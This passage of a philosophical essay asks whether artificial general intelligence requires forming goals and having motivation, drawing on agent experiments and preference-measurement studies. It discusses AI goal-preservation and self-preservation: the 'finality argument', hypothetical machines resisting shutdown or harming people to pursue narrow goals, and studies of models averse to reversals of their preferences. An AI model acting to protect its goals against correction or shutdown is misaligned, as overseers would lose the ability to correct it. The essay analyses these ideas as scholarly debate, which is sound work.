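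A player can infer the wrong goal. If it decides that the aim is to collect blue squares, but the level ends when it reaches an exit, it has misjudged what the designer intended. A child who collects the squares because she likes blue hasn't made an error, though she would score badly. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures how well a player discovers the goal the designer set. Discovering that goal is closer to deriving a subgoal than to choosing a final goal, since the player already has the goal of winning and has to find out what counts as winning.

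One objection is that people get many of their goals in this way. A new nurse watches what happens on the ward, works out what matters there and soon cares about it. But she both works out what the ward needs and makes it her own aim, and a person can do the first without the second. A burglar may know exactly why a family installed an alarm without sharing their goal.

Taken literally, Will Conner's condition requires only that a system form new goals in novel situations, and Astra seems to do this in one game after another. Anyone who still thinks Astra lacks the relevant ability must also be requiring it to adopt goals that nobody intended it to have, and should add that requirement to the condition.

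Each game also has a fixed winning state, so there is a correct goal. ARC Prize points out that the games are closed-ended, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is no evidence of how a system would act when several goals are reasonable and nobody has chosen between them.

### Goals that a system invents in order to learn

Researchers have been building machines that choose what to practise since at least the 1990s. One method rewards a robot for prediction error, so that it seeks out things it can't yet predict. But a robot trained this way can get stuck watching television static forever, because it will never learn to predict it. Another method rewards learning progress, meaning the fall in prediction error. Suppose that after an hour of practice the robot's error in predicting where a thrown ball will land has fallen from 50 cm to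 20 cm, while its predictions about the static are as bad as ever. It gets a reward for practising with the ball and none for watching the static, so it goes back to the ball. Once it can predict its throws well, its error stops falling and the reward ends, so it looks for something else to practise.

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is this machine playing?* that earlier work on curiosity and self-generated goals uses an engineered signal to define progress. The robot picks the activity, but its designers have decided what makes an activity worth picking.

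Language models can write a goal in a sentence, which makes inventing one much easier. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that takes prompts and feedback from a user but sets its own tasks, so it "appears" to choose its own goals. The word "appears" is justified because setting a task is a built-in stage of the agent's loop.

Cloos and colleagues left out that stage. They gave coding assistants a simulated body on an island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and told them how to move, jump, carry and throw. They set no task. Thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 each spent thirty hours there. Every hour the island and the agent's working context were reset, but the agent kept its notes.

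The agents set themselves many challenges. One tried to hop all the way around a ring of eight cubes without touching the ground. Another announced a juggling record, then checked its logs and found the catches had been too quick to be genuine. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. A third drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions.

Some of this activity taught them useful skills. Cloos and colleagues later gave these agents, and thirteen newcomers, an hour at each of four set tasks:

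- Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the newcomers.
- The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5.
- Only three of the experienced agents failed to throw a block onto that point from the ground, compared with more than half of the newcomers.
- The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

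The underlying model was the same in both groups, so the notes must have made the difference. When the researchers erased one agent's notes on making extra blocks by throwing the rock, its average number of towers fell from six to two. Six agents also discovered that a block goes much higher if you throw it in mid-jump, which the island's designers hadn't known. But one agent had wrongly noted that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that note.

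The thirteen agents did have some direction, because a file in their workspace described them as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring and learning. This matters little if the goal condition requires only the ability to form goals. Telling an agent to be curious is then no worse than telling someone in an exam to write an essay on any subject they like, and these agents clearly passed. But if the condition requires a propensity to form goals, the result is weaker evidence, because the file was part of the cause.

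### What language models do without a task

Experiments that leave a model alone come closer to measuring propensity. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six leading models three times each, telling them they had no task and could do what they wanted. The agents could store memories and send messages to a human operator. Each run lasted ten cycles, and each cycle began with the agent's notes from the one before.

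Each of the 18 runs fell into one of three patterns. In seven, the agent set itself a project and carried it out. One of these agents read about how ants find food, came up with an algorithm in which simulated ants also leave a "keep away" scent, and wrote code for it. It couldn't run the code, but it found four bugs by thinking it through. In four runs, the agent experimented on its own thinking, such as by trying to predict its next action. In the other seven, it philosophised about its own nature.

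The choice depended heavily on the model. All six runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider thinks this probably reflects what the models learned in training rather than real self-awareness. The prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so doing nothing would have been a strange response.

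Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, found much less activity. They gave ten models, mostly small or older ones, the files of an imaginary public service, such as a hospital planning its staffing for the next three months. The files contained problems that needed attention, including missing data and reviews awaiting a decision. In 1,800 runs the prompt set no task, and one version of it was just "Do what you want."

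| | No task | Told to write a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Read the service's records | 96.9% | 50.0% |
| Produced a file or chose a task | 18.7% | 86.0% |

In 80.3% of the runs without a task, the model wrote nothing and carried on, mostly reading and rereading, until it ran out of turns or time. In 32.4%, its output included a statement that it needed an instruction.

The prompt for another 600 runs was to look at the files and see what needed doing. Nine of the models mentioned at least one of the problems in 59% of their runs but worked on one in only 3.1%. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on one in 87% of its runs, though in 35% it also wrote a file that contradicted the records. The other nine were often able to infer a possible goal but rarely took it up.

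*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* calls the missing step the "activation problem". The system must decide whether a situation requires action at all and, if so, whether to act now, ask, wait or keep watching. Suppose a personal assistant notices a serious fault in a system at its user's work, some messages about a school event and a sign that the user hasn't moved for hours. Its standing goals cover all three, so it doesn't need to invent a new goal, but it still has to decide which to raise first.

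Leaving the files alone may sometimes have been good judgement, since few hospitals would want software to rewrite the staffing plan because someone had said "Do what you want." The models also could not ask a user questions. But they stated that the files should stay as they were in only 0.8% of runs, and in over half they wrote nothing and gave no reason.

Developers can also discourage this sort of initiative. *OpenLife* (2026) reports on six long-running agents built on software whose default instructions stated that the agent had no independent goals. The agents mostly reacted to people and to one another. Changing the set-up made them more active, but not self-sustaining. The developers attributed this partly to inadequate machinery for sustained work and partly to a world that gave the agents almost no way to earn money.

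These studies show that the same kind of technology can look as if it has a lot of initiative or almost none, depending on the model, the prompt and the surroundings. A propensity to form goals is therefore a poor condition for AGI, because editing a text file could change whether a system met it without changing what the system could understand or work out. The ability to form goals is a more plausible condition, but a system could meet it without ever forming a goal.

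### A general intelligence that only answers questions

Some researchers think the goal condition is wrong even as a requirement on ability, because a system could be generally intelligent while only answering questions and performing limited tasks. Chen and colleagues give the Oracle of Delphi as an example. Two proposals from AI safety research are more detailed, because they are meant to get the benefits of advanced AI without building an agent that might pursue the wrong goals.

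In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler suggested thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services instead of a single mind. One service might translate, another design circuits and another check the designs. Each would do a bounded job with limited time and resources, and then stop. The collection would be general because some services would develop new ones. To make software that identifies beetles, for example, some services would gather the data, others would train a model and others would test it. Although no part of the collection would want anything, it could eventually do any task that people wanted done, including improving AI.

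Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different system in 2025, called Scientist AI. One part comes up with theories to explain observations, and another uses those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of a single confident answer. They want it to explain the world without trying to change it or please anybody. This is nearly the opposite of Bennett's artificial scientist, which must have motives.

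Choosing which experiment to do may not require goals, because the choice can be put as a question with a calculable answer. Suppose two theories are equally likely. In one experiment, the first theory gives a 95% chance that a liquid will turn blue and the second gives 5%. In another, the chances are 60% and 50%. If the liquid turns blue, the odds in favour of the first theory become 19 to 1 in the first experiment but only 6 to 5 in the second. A system can work out that the first experiment would be more informative without caring which theory is true or whether anyone does the experiment.

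### Agency as a set of abilities

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) gives a reason to think such systems are possible. Ngo distinguishes what designers select a system to do well from what the system itself wants. For example, evolution gave insects instincts to build complex societies, but no insect has the goal of building one. He suggests that having goals of one's own involves six further abilities, each of which comes in degrees.

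| Ability | What it involves | A system with little of it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | A physics model that leaves itself out of its picture of the world |
| Planning | Considering many possible courses of action, including long ones | A system trained to consider only certain kinds of plan |
| Consequentialism | Choosing plans for the value of their outcomes | A system that mostly follows fixed rules |
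| Scale | Taking account of effects that are far away or a long time off | A system that cares only about small, local events |
| Coherence | Working as a whole towards one plan | A system whose parts pull in different directions |
| Flexibility | Changing its plans when circumstances change | A system that can carry out a plan but not rethink it |

Ngo offers this as a starting point rather than a complete definition. A calculator probably has none of the six traits. A satnav has a little consequentialism, because it sends drivers around traffic jams. A question-answering system could lack planning or consequentialism, or it could plan only its own thinking, by deciding which part of a problem to solve first.

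Ngo argues that high intelligence alone doesn't produce these abilities. Training has to develop them, and will do so only if they help the system succeed in training. Human vision, for instance, is useful and sophisticated but not very goal-directed in itself. Understanding the world and changing it seem closely linked to us, perhaps because our ancestors survived by acting on what they understood. A machine trained mainly to answer questions would have a different history.

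The later experiments fit this view fairly well. Szeider's models differed consistently in what they did with their freedom, as you would expect if training produces these tendencies. But the experiments don't rule out the alternative, that goals tend to come with intelligence. In the island study, an AI judge scored agents running Opus about five times as high for playful behaviour as agents running Haiku, a smaller and less capable model. Opus may have had more training as an agent, but it is also more intelligent, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

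### Whether long, open-ended work already requires goals

Ngo also presents the opposing case. Humans may have developed general intelligence because they had to pursue goals in an open-ended world. If developers train AI in complicated environments, systems that plan far ahead will tend to do better, so training will favour agency. Competition between systems may strengthen this effect. Customers will also want agency, because a system that tries to help you understand something may be more useful than one that just answers each question accurately.

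These are good reasons to expect people to build AGI with goals, but they don't show that AGI needs goals. To show that, someone has to find work that a system can't do without them.

The obvious candidate is a project that takes months and runs into unforeseen problems, such as developing a vaccine. Instructions written on the first day would not be enough, so whoever runs the project must keep noticing what has changed and deciding what to do next.

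But a system that only answers questions could do much of this. Each morning a person could give it the latest results, ask for the best next step towards a vaccine, and carry out the answer. The person doesn't need to understand the plan, so a short program could replace them by sending the results, asking the same question and passing the answer to laboratory robots. The combination would behave like an agent with a long-term goal and constantly changing subgoals, though nearly all of its intelligence would come from the system's answers.

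ARC-AGI-3 works in this way on a small scale. On each turn, the software gives the model the current state of the game and carries out the action it chooses. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only its replies from earlier turns, yet Astra scored 62.7%. When its reasoning was kept too, it scored almost 100% with the same goal. At least in these games, continuity of thought helped a great deal, and the model could succeed without a final goal of its own. The games are much shorter and tidier than vaccine research, so they only modestly support the same conclusion about real projects.

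The vaccine project poses a harder problem for Drexler's services, because someone or something has to divide it into bounded jobs, notice when the division no longer makes sense and draw up a new one. If people do this, the services lack an important cognitive ability. If a planning service does it, that service must be able to derive subgoals over a long period. The reply about long work therefore establishes that a general intelligence needs the ability to work out subgoals. It doesn't establish that the system must pursue them without being asked, let alone that it must have a final goal.

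In practice, a system that waits for questions would also fail to volunteer useful information. If a patient asks only about a sore knee, a good doctor may still mention an odd-looking mole on the patient's arm, but a system that strictly answered the question would not. You could fix this with a program that asked the system every few minutes, "Is there anything I should know?" The program could also prompt the system to invent goals by asking, "What would be worth trying on this island?"

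A defender of the goal condition can reply that the program supplies what the system lacked, just as an engine won't run without a spark plug, however simple the spark plug is. This is a fair point about an autonomous worker, which does need something to keep it going, and OpenAI's definition of AGI requires one. It is less convincing about general intelligence. Before anyone added the program, the system could already say what to aim for, how to get there and when to change course, and a few lines of code that repeat a question don't make it better at any of these.

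## Motivation and the origin of final goals

A system could list worthwhile goals without tending to pursue any of them. The fifth condition therefore requires motivation, a word that covers at least three things.

| Sense | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representing a goal | Containing some description of the goal | A historian can explain what Napoleon wanted in 1812 |
| Being disposed to pursue it | Tending to do whatever seems likely to achieve the goal | A homing missile turns whenever its target turns |
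| Caring about it | Success or failure matters to the system itself | A parent searches for a lost child |

The historian has no plans to invade Russia, and the missile presumably doesn't mind if it misses.

Philosophers often separate the first sense from the second by "direction of fit". If a forecast says 20°C and the day reaches only 15°C, the forecast was wrong. If you set a thermostat to 20°C and the room is at 15°C, the setting isn't wrong, and the heating comes on to warm the room. Beliefs are like the forecast and desires are like the setting. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into a simple AI agent, which stores its beliefs about the world separately from its preferences about what it will observe. The agent has to navigate a T-shaped maze that contains cheese and an electric shock. Without the preferences, it could know where both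 were and have no reason to choose the cheese.

Language models have no such labelled store of preferences, so researchers have to infer any preferences from behaviour or from patterns inside the model.

Caring is harder to define. In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) thinks that things matter to organisms, and not to machines, because an organism's life depends precariously on its surroundings. Whether caring also requires feelings or consciousness is a separate question.

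### Whether a narrow agent could become a general one

Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, use "desire" in the second sense. To desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions you believe are likely to bring it about, with or without any feeling. They ask whether AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games better than any human, could turn itself into a general agent, meaning one that can act in many different kinds of situation. Their argument goes roughly like this:

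1. Beliefs alone can't produce action. An agent also needs desires.
2. An agent is general only to the extent that its desires are "productive", meaning that they can direct its behaviour in many different situations.
3. An agent can learn new beliefs from the world, but it can get new desires only from desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
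4. A desire can't produce another desire that is more productive than itself.
5. So an agent with only narrow desires can't make itself general, however much it learns.

A rabbit's hunger is productive because it produces different desires in different situations. When the rabbit sees some salad, its hunger produces a desire to eat the salad. AlphaZero's desire to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position can produce a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not a desire to make paperclips. Jebari and Lundborg don't think AlphaZero even wants to win chess matches. If it did, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

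Jebari and Lundborg can defend the fourth premise against an apparent counterexample. Someone who wants one very rare stamp may decide that they have to get rich, and the desire to be rich can direct an entire career. Jebari and Lundborg can reply that the desire for the stamp was productive all along, since it could direct the same career given the right beliefs. This reply makes the premise true almost by definition. It also means that you can't tell how productive a desire is by watching a system that knows very little.

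Jebari and Lundborg's own example, Iron Ore AI, illustrates the problem. This imaginary machine's goal is to make pig iron from iron ore, and it seems specialised only because it is ignorant. As it learns more, it discovers ore under people's homes and starts planning to remove the homes. They accept that such a machine would be dangerous, but think nobody is likely to build one by mistake.

In his *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence*, Richard Ngo denies the third premise. He asks how an AI gets its first desire in any area if desires come only from other desires. His answer is that training can change the system itself. An untrained AI has no desires, but after enough training on the video game StarCraft, it wants to win. Training in a sufficiently complex environment might produce a general agent in the same way.

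Jebari and Lundborg could reply that the training algorithm is an outside influence, which their premise allows. Ngo responds that you could just as well treat the algorithm as part of the agent, in which case the new desire came from inside. The choice is arbitrary, so we can't learn much from it about what AI systems will do. The argument is still right about AlphaZero as it stands, because no amount of chess practice will make it want paperclips. It is less reassuring about language models, which are first trained to predict text and end up able to pursue almost any goal a user types in.

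The argument also wouldn't show that AGI needs motivation of its own, because a programmer could supply the productive desire, as with Iron Ore AI. And Jebari and Lundborg distinguish general agency from intelligence, which they define as an agent's ability to change the world in accordance with its desires. They therefore count AlphaZero as superintelligent with respect to its one narrow desire.

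Ngo thinks this definition is too generous, since a rock that desired to behave like a rock would also be superintelligent. He points out that it rests on a misquotation of Legg and Hutter, who measure the ability to achieve goals in general rather than the agent's own goals. On their definition, a general intelligence must be able to serve many different goals, but those goals can all come from outside the agent. Ngo doesn't adopt their definition either, because he thinks separating agency from intelligence will require a new one.

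### Living things and their goals

Jaeger thinks it matters where a goal comes from. He argues that general intelligence requires setting one's own goals, that only a system that continually makes and maintains itself can do this, and that algorithms don't make themselves. He concludes that no algorithm can be AGI.

The second premise depends on a biological idea called autopoiesis, or self-manufacture. A living cell makes proteins, but they work only if they fold into the right shapes, which requires the right chemical conditions inside the cell. The cell maintains those conditions by controlling what passes through its membrane, which it builds partly from proteins. Each part of the process helps produce the others. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it doesn't build the parts that sustain it.

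For Jaeger, this gives every organism a first goal, to stay alive. A bacterium that swims towards food is acting on its own behalf, though it has no thoughts or intentions and nobody told it to swim there. An algorithm gets its instructions, its data and the computer it runs on from somebody else. Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-production, and that researchers have known this for decades. But he thinks a simulation would always be incomplete, and that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come from a biology laboratory.

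One objection is that human goals came from outside too. Nobody chooses to feel hungry or to fear falling. Natural selection gave us these motives because they helped our ancestors survive and have children. Jebari and Lundborg describe selection as a kind of "programmer". If goals from outside don't count as one's own, humans seem to have none of their own.

Jaeger can answer that a programmer is an agent with wants and evolution is not, but it is hard to see why this difference should matter so much. Shepherds bred collies to herd sheep for human purposes, yet a collie that rounds up children is surely following its own urge. Conversely, suppose that a cosmic ray corrupts a delivery robot's memory and the robot starts collecting traffic cones. Nobody imposed this goal, but the robot is no more intelligent than before and no closer to being alive.

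Jaeger's argument would be better if it relied only on how a system works now, not on its history. The collie would still differ from the robot because only the collie maintains itself. This version would also apply sensibly to a bacterium that scientists assemble from scratch to eat spilled oil. Although designed, the bacterium would have to keep itself alive, so it would have goals in the same sense as any other bacterium.

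This version helps explain caring, because a system that can fall apart has something to lose. It gives less support to the claim that general intelligence needs self-maintenance. A bacterium maintains itself but can't do arithmetic, and many of the goals that seem most typical of human intelligence have little to do with staying alive. A mathematician may spend ten years on a problem about prime numbers even if the work somewhat harms her health. Jaeger could say that such goals ultimately grow out of a living thing's need to survive. That may be true of people, but he would still have to show that a machine couldn't work on the same problem without that need.

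Bruiger's view is close to Jaeger's, but he is less sure that a machine could never have goals related to its own well-being. He suspects that researchers seeking complete autonomy in machines will move towards artificial organisms, and warns that they may regret it, because such a machine's goals could conflict with its makers'.

### Whether an intelligent agent would keep its final goal

Unlike Jaeger, Totschnig thinks an artificial general intelligence could come to choose its own final goals. His argument conflicts with two common claims about intelligent agents.

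The orthogonality thesis is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, even counting grains of sand. The claim is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for moving from this claim to a much stronger one about which goals AI is likely to have. The thesis also leaves open whether an intelligent system needs a final goal at all, and whether it could change the one it has.

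The second claim is that an intelligent agent will protect its final goal. Totschnig calls the reasoning for this "the finality argument":

1. A rational agent judges every option by its current final goal.
2. Changing that goal would normally make the agent less likely to achieve it.
3. So a rational agent normally won't change its final goal.

The mathematician Olle Häggström defends this view in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). Suppose a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible is considering whether to protect ecosystems instead. It expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps its goal and a thousand if it switches. It still wants paperclips while it is deciding, so it keeps its goal.

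There are exceptions. In another of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI that can read the machine's code orders it to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If the machine obeys, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of a mountain. The machine rewrites its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

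Totschnig considers two quick objections to the finality argument and finds neither decisive. The first is that people sometimes change their ultimate goals, as when a political activist gives up the cause to concentrate on her family. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution left us with competing urges, so the activist never had a single final goal. The second objection is that it seems stupid never to reconsider a final goal. Defenders reply that it seems stupid to us, and that we shouldn't expect a machine to share our reactions.

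His main objection is that goals aren't separate from an agent's understanding of the world, partly because what a goal means depends on that understanding. If a machine has used up all the paper in the universe and everyone who might use a paperclip, it's unclear whether the bent pieces of wire it makes are still paperclips. A precise technical definition wouldn't necessarily help, because technical terms rest on theories that may turn out to be wrong. An eighteenth-century chemist might have told a machine to collect phlogiston, a substance people then thought burning things released. There is no phlogiston, so the machine would have to abandon the goal or decide what the chemist would have wanted instead.

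A machine that reinterpreted its final goal in this way would be working out what the goal required rather than choosing a new one. Totschnig counts this as full autonomy for all practical purposes, which seems too strong. A judge deciding whether an old law about carriages applies to cars has real discretion, but she is still trying to apply a law that somebody else made. Totschnig is right, though, that the machine's designers might not recognise the result.

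The other part of his objection concerns whether the goal is worth pursuing:

1. A general intelligence would understand the world in general, including itself and the nature of goals.
2. It would therefore know that a goal has a claim on it only if some value supports that goal.
3. So it would adopt only goals that seemed valid in the light of the values it recognised.

The last step is the weakest. A chess enthusiast may agree that nothing in the universe makes checkmate worth pursuing and still enjoy the game as much as ever. To give up a goal for lack of justification, a machine would apparently have to want its goals to be justified, and Totschnig doesn't show that understanding alone would produce this desire.

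The biologist Patrik Lindenfors put a similar challenge to Häggström, asking why a brilliant paperclip maker couldn't see that protecting ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its goal had never been simply to make paperclips, but to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This reply protects the finality argument. But if every change of goal shows that the old goal wasn't final, developers can't use the argument to predict whether a real machine will keep the goal they meant to give it.

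Totschnig pointed out in 2020 that a self-driving car cannot question its purpose because it knows only about traffic. Current language models know a great deal about ethics and still do most of what people ask. This is only slight evidence against his view, because developers train models to be helpful, and a model might also consider helpfulness a good goal.

If Totschnig is right, goal autonomy will come with general intelligence whether or not anyone lists it as a condition. It would then be necessary for general intelligence but not part of what general intelligence is, like a supply of energy. If a system never questioned a goal, however absurd, that would be evidence that it didn't fully understand goals.

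### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find a related problem in a standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. In outline, the argument is:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they wouldn't be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

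They think "intelligence" means something different in each premise. In the first it means general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. People can think about whether a goal is worth having, so a machine that far surpassed us in every area should be able to as well. If the second premise is about general intelligence, they see no good reason to believe it. If the first is about instrumental intelligence, they doubt that a machine with this kind of intelligence could become dangerous enough without also becoming able to question its goals.

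Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. People who worry about existential risk expect it to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, and perhaps that killing everyone would improve its chances. But they don't seem to expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. The two find this distinction arbitrary. An adult playing chess with a small child can stop thinking about the next move, notice that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

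Häggström replies that all intelligence is instrumental, including the intelligence we use to think about ethics. He distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everyone would be bad, but if "bad" means "leading to fewer wins", it would correctly conclude that killing everyone wasn't bad in itself. Greater intelligence makes it harder to accept false claims, so a clever person is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

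This reply assumes that "bad" means bad for the agent's goals. Häggström admits that things look different if there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's goals, and leaves that question open. But even if such facts exist, knowing them might not change what the machine does. Müller and Cannon themselves consider a machine with moral insight but no moral motivation, and don't rule it out.

In defining AGI, it helps to separate the ability to evaluate final goals from the tendency to act on the evaluation. Müller and Cannon make a good case that general intelligence includes the ability. A machine that could plan a war but couldn't follow an argument about whether to start one would lack an ability that most adults have. But a civil servant can write an excellent memo on why a policy is misguided and then carry out the policy. She may deserve criticism for this, but it doesn't show that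 she lacks intelligence.

### Measuring what language models prefer

Some experiments suggest that language models have preferences their developers never intended. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them to 23 models in pairs, with each pair in both orders. The model had to answer only "A" or "B" to indicate which outcome it would prefer.

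They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers that say how much the model values each outcome, that would explain the choices. Because models don't always answer the same question in the same way, the utility of each outcome *x* has an average μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which measures how much it fluctuates. The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

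where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1.0, a free umbrella has 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.18. The formula gives Φ(0.6 / 0.6) = Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

This sort of formula predicted the choices of larger models better. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the largest had them in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. In a separate test with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

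Some of the preferences were alarming. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve for the utility of saving *N* lives there:

U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*.

Mazeika and colleagues used these curves to calculate how many lives in one country the model treated as equal to one life in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed to treat about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life, although the researchers note that it might deny this preference if asked directly.

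They also looked for signs that models value some things only as means. In one type of scenario, for example, one state leads to a good outcome with a probability of 70% and another with a probability of 20%. If the good outcome is worth 10 and the alternative 0, an agent that values the states only for where they lead should value the first at 7 and the second at 2. Larger models came closer to this pattern, and it disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. This is some evidence of a difference between final goals and subgoals. A preference for the parrot over the umbrella doesn't show whether the model values parrots for their own sake.

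In another test relevant to the finality argument, Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which the model's preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to be more averse to the bigger reversals, as the argument predicts. But the test only measured the models' stated preferences between futures, and the researchers don't claim that current models actively resist changes to their values.

### How stable the preferences are

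The formula treats inconsistent answers as random noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption on seven models. If there is only one noisy ranking, and a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. All seven models broke this rule too often for noise to explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same.

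In one case, a model had to decide who should die in a car accident. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several rankings, each consistent in itself, and that a different one may guide each answer. Suppose that a model uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

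- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

A model that follows the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each in two-thirds of cases. Its choices look incoherent even though each ranking is coherent. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did.

This is a problem for the idea that a model has one set of values, but there are two reasons not to make too much of it. First, the seven models were mostly small, and Mazeika and colleagues found the fewest cycles in the largest models. Second, some models also seemed to have several rankings of American cities by population. This suggests unreliable judgement about facts rather than conflicting desires, and the several rankings of moral choices may partly reflect unreliable judgement too.

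Models' choices also depend on context. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, asking the question either by itself or as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video blog script. The broad order of outcomes across categories stayed much the same, but exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. For example, a model's choices might imply that one life is worth two others in one context and five in another.

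If utility follows the curve above, exchange rates are very sensitive to small changes in *b*. If *a* is 1 for both countries, a difference of 2.3 between their values of *b* gives a rate of 10 to 1, because e^2.3 is about 10. Increasing that difference by only 0.9 multiplies the rate by about 2.5. Such a small shift could leave most of the ranking intact, so the ten-to-one figure is a much less reliable guide to GPT-4o's values than its ranking of Japan ahead.

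Changing only the order of the options can change a model's answer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports how 30 models chose between short-term and long-term options. Many were least consistent at intermediate time spans. For Claude models, order had the largest effect when the long-term option was 20 to 50 years away.

People are also inconsistent, and their preferences change with context. A man may be generous at a wedding and mean in a business negotiation, yet have motives on both occasions. So unstable preferences don't show that a model has no motivation, but they make it harder to credit the model with a final goal, because a final goal should guide an agent in many different situations.

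### From preferences to effort

A stable ranking could still have no effect on what a system does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) first repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues with seven models, and the rankings predicted 94% of held-out choices. The same models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. Each model was told that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was near either the top or the bottom of that model's ranking. Other AI models judged the entries without knowing whether each was written for a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome.

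| What the researchers compared | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal to make an effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Telling the model it was "world-class", against telling it that it was "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. An appeal for effort improved the models' work, so they could clearly do better, but the prospect of an outcome they had ranked highly didn't improve it. In the terms of the first table, they seemed to represent an order of preference without being disposed to work for the outcomes they ranked highest.

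There are other explanations. Developers train models to do good work for everyone, which may hide preferences that would otherwise affect quality. A conscientious surgeon, for example, has preferences about people but operates just as carefully on a patient she dislikes. The models may also not have believed in the sponsor, but they hadn't simply ignored the prize, because they did worse when winning would have funded something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, which may be why those outcomes affected the models' work when their own rankings didn't.

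Another experiment, reported in *Value Leakage* (2026), did find an effect of this general kind. How long models persisted with a task that earned a donation depended on who would receive the money. Persistence and quality are different measures, and a preference could affect one without the other, as when someone who dislikes a job does it properly but goes home early.

Models can also be tested for preferences about the work itself. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out, so that the choices had consequences. The models tended to prefer technical jobs to real estate, explaining concepts to giving relationship advice, and well-written prompts to badly written ones. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. According to *Social Priors* (2026), the largest preference found so far in this line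 of research is against tedious tasks.

Wang and colleagues think that training objectives don't explain many of these preferences, such as one for leisure. Some may come from human writing, since models learn from text in which people often complain about boring work. An aversion to tedium learned this way could still be the model's own, just as a collie's urge to herd can be its own even though shepherds bred it.

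These experiments are the best evidence so far that models are disposed to choose some things over others. They are much weaker evidence that models have final goals. A model that avoids dull tasks when it has a choice will usually do them when told to, and none of the experiments gave models a chance to spend weeks arranging their circumstances to avoid dull work. The experiments also can't show that models care about what they choose, because a model would pick the poem over the spreadsheet whether it was glad to avoid the spreadsheet or was just continuing a familiar pattern in human text.

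## Counterexamples to the sufficiency of the conditions

It isn't clear that any current model has motives of its own. But if the five conditions are jointly sufficient, any machine that met them all would be AGI. Philosophers have described machines that seem to do everything right but that few people would call intelligent.

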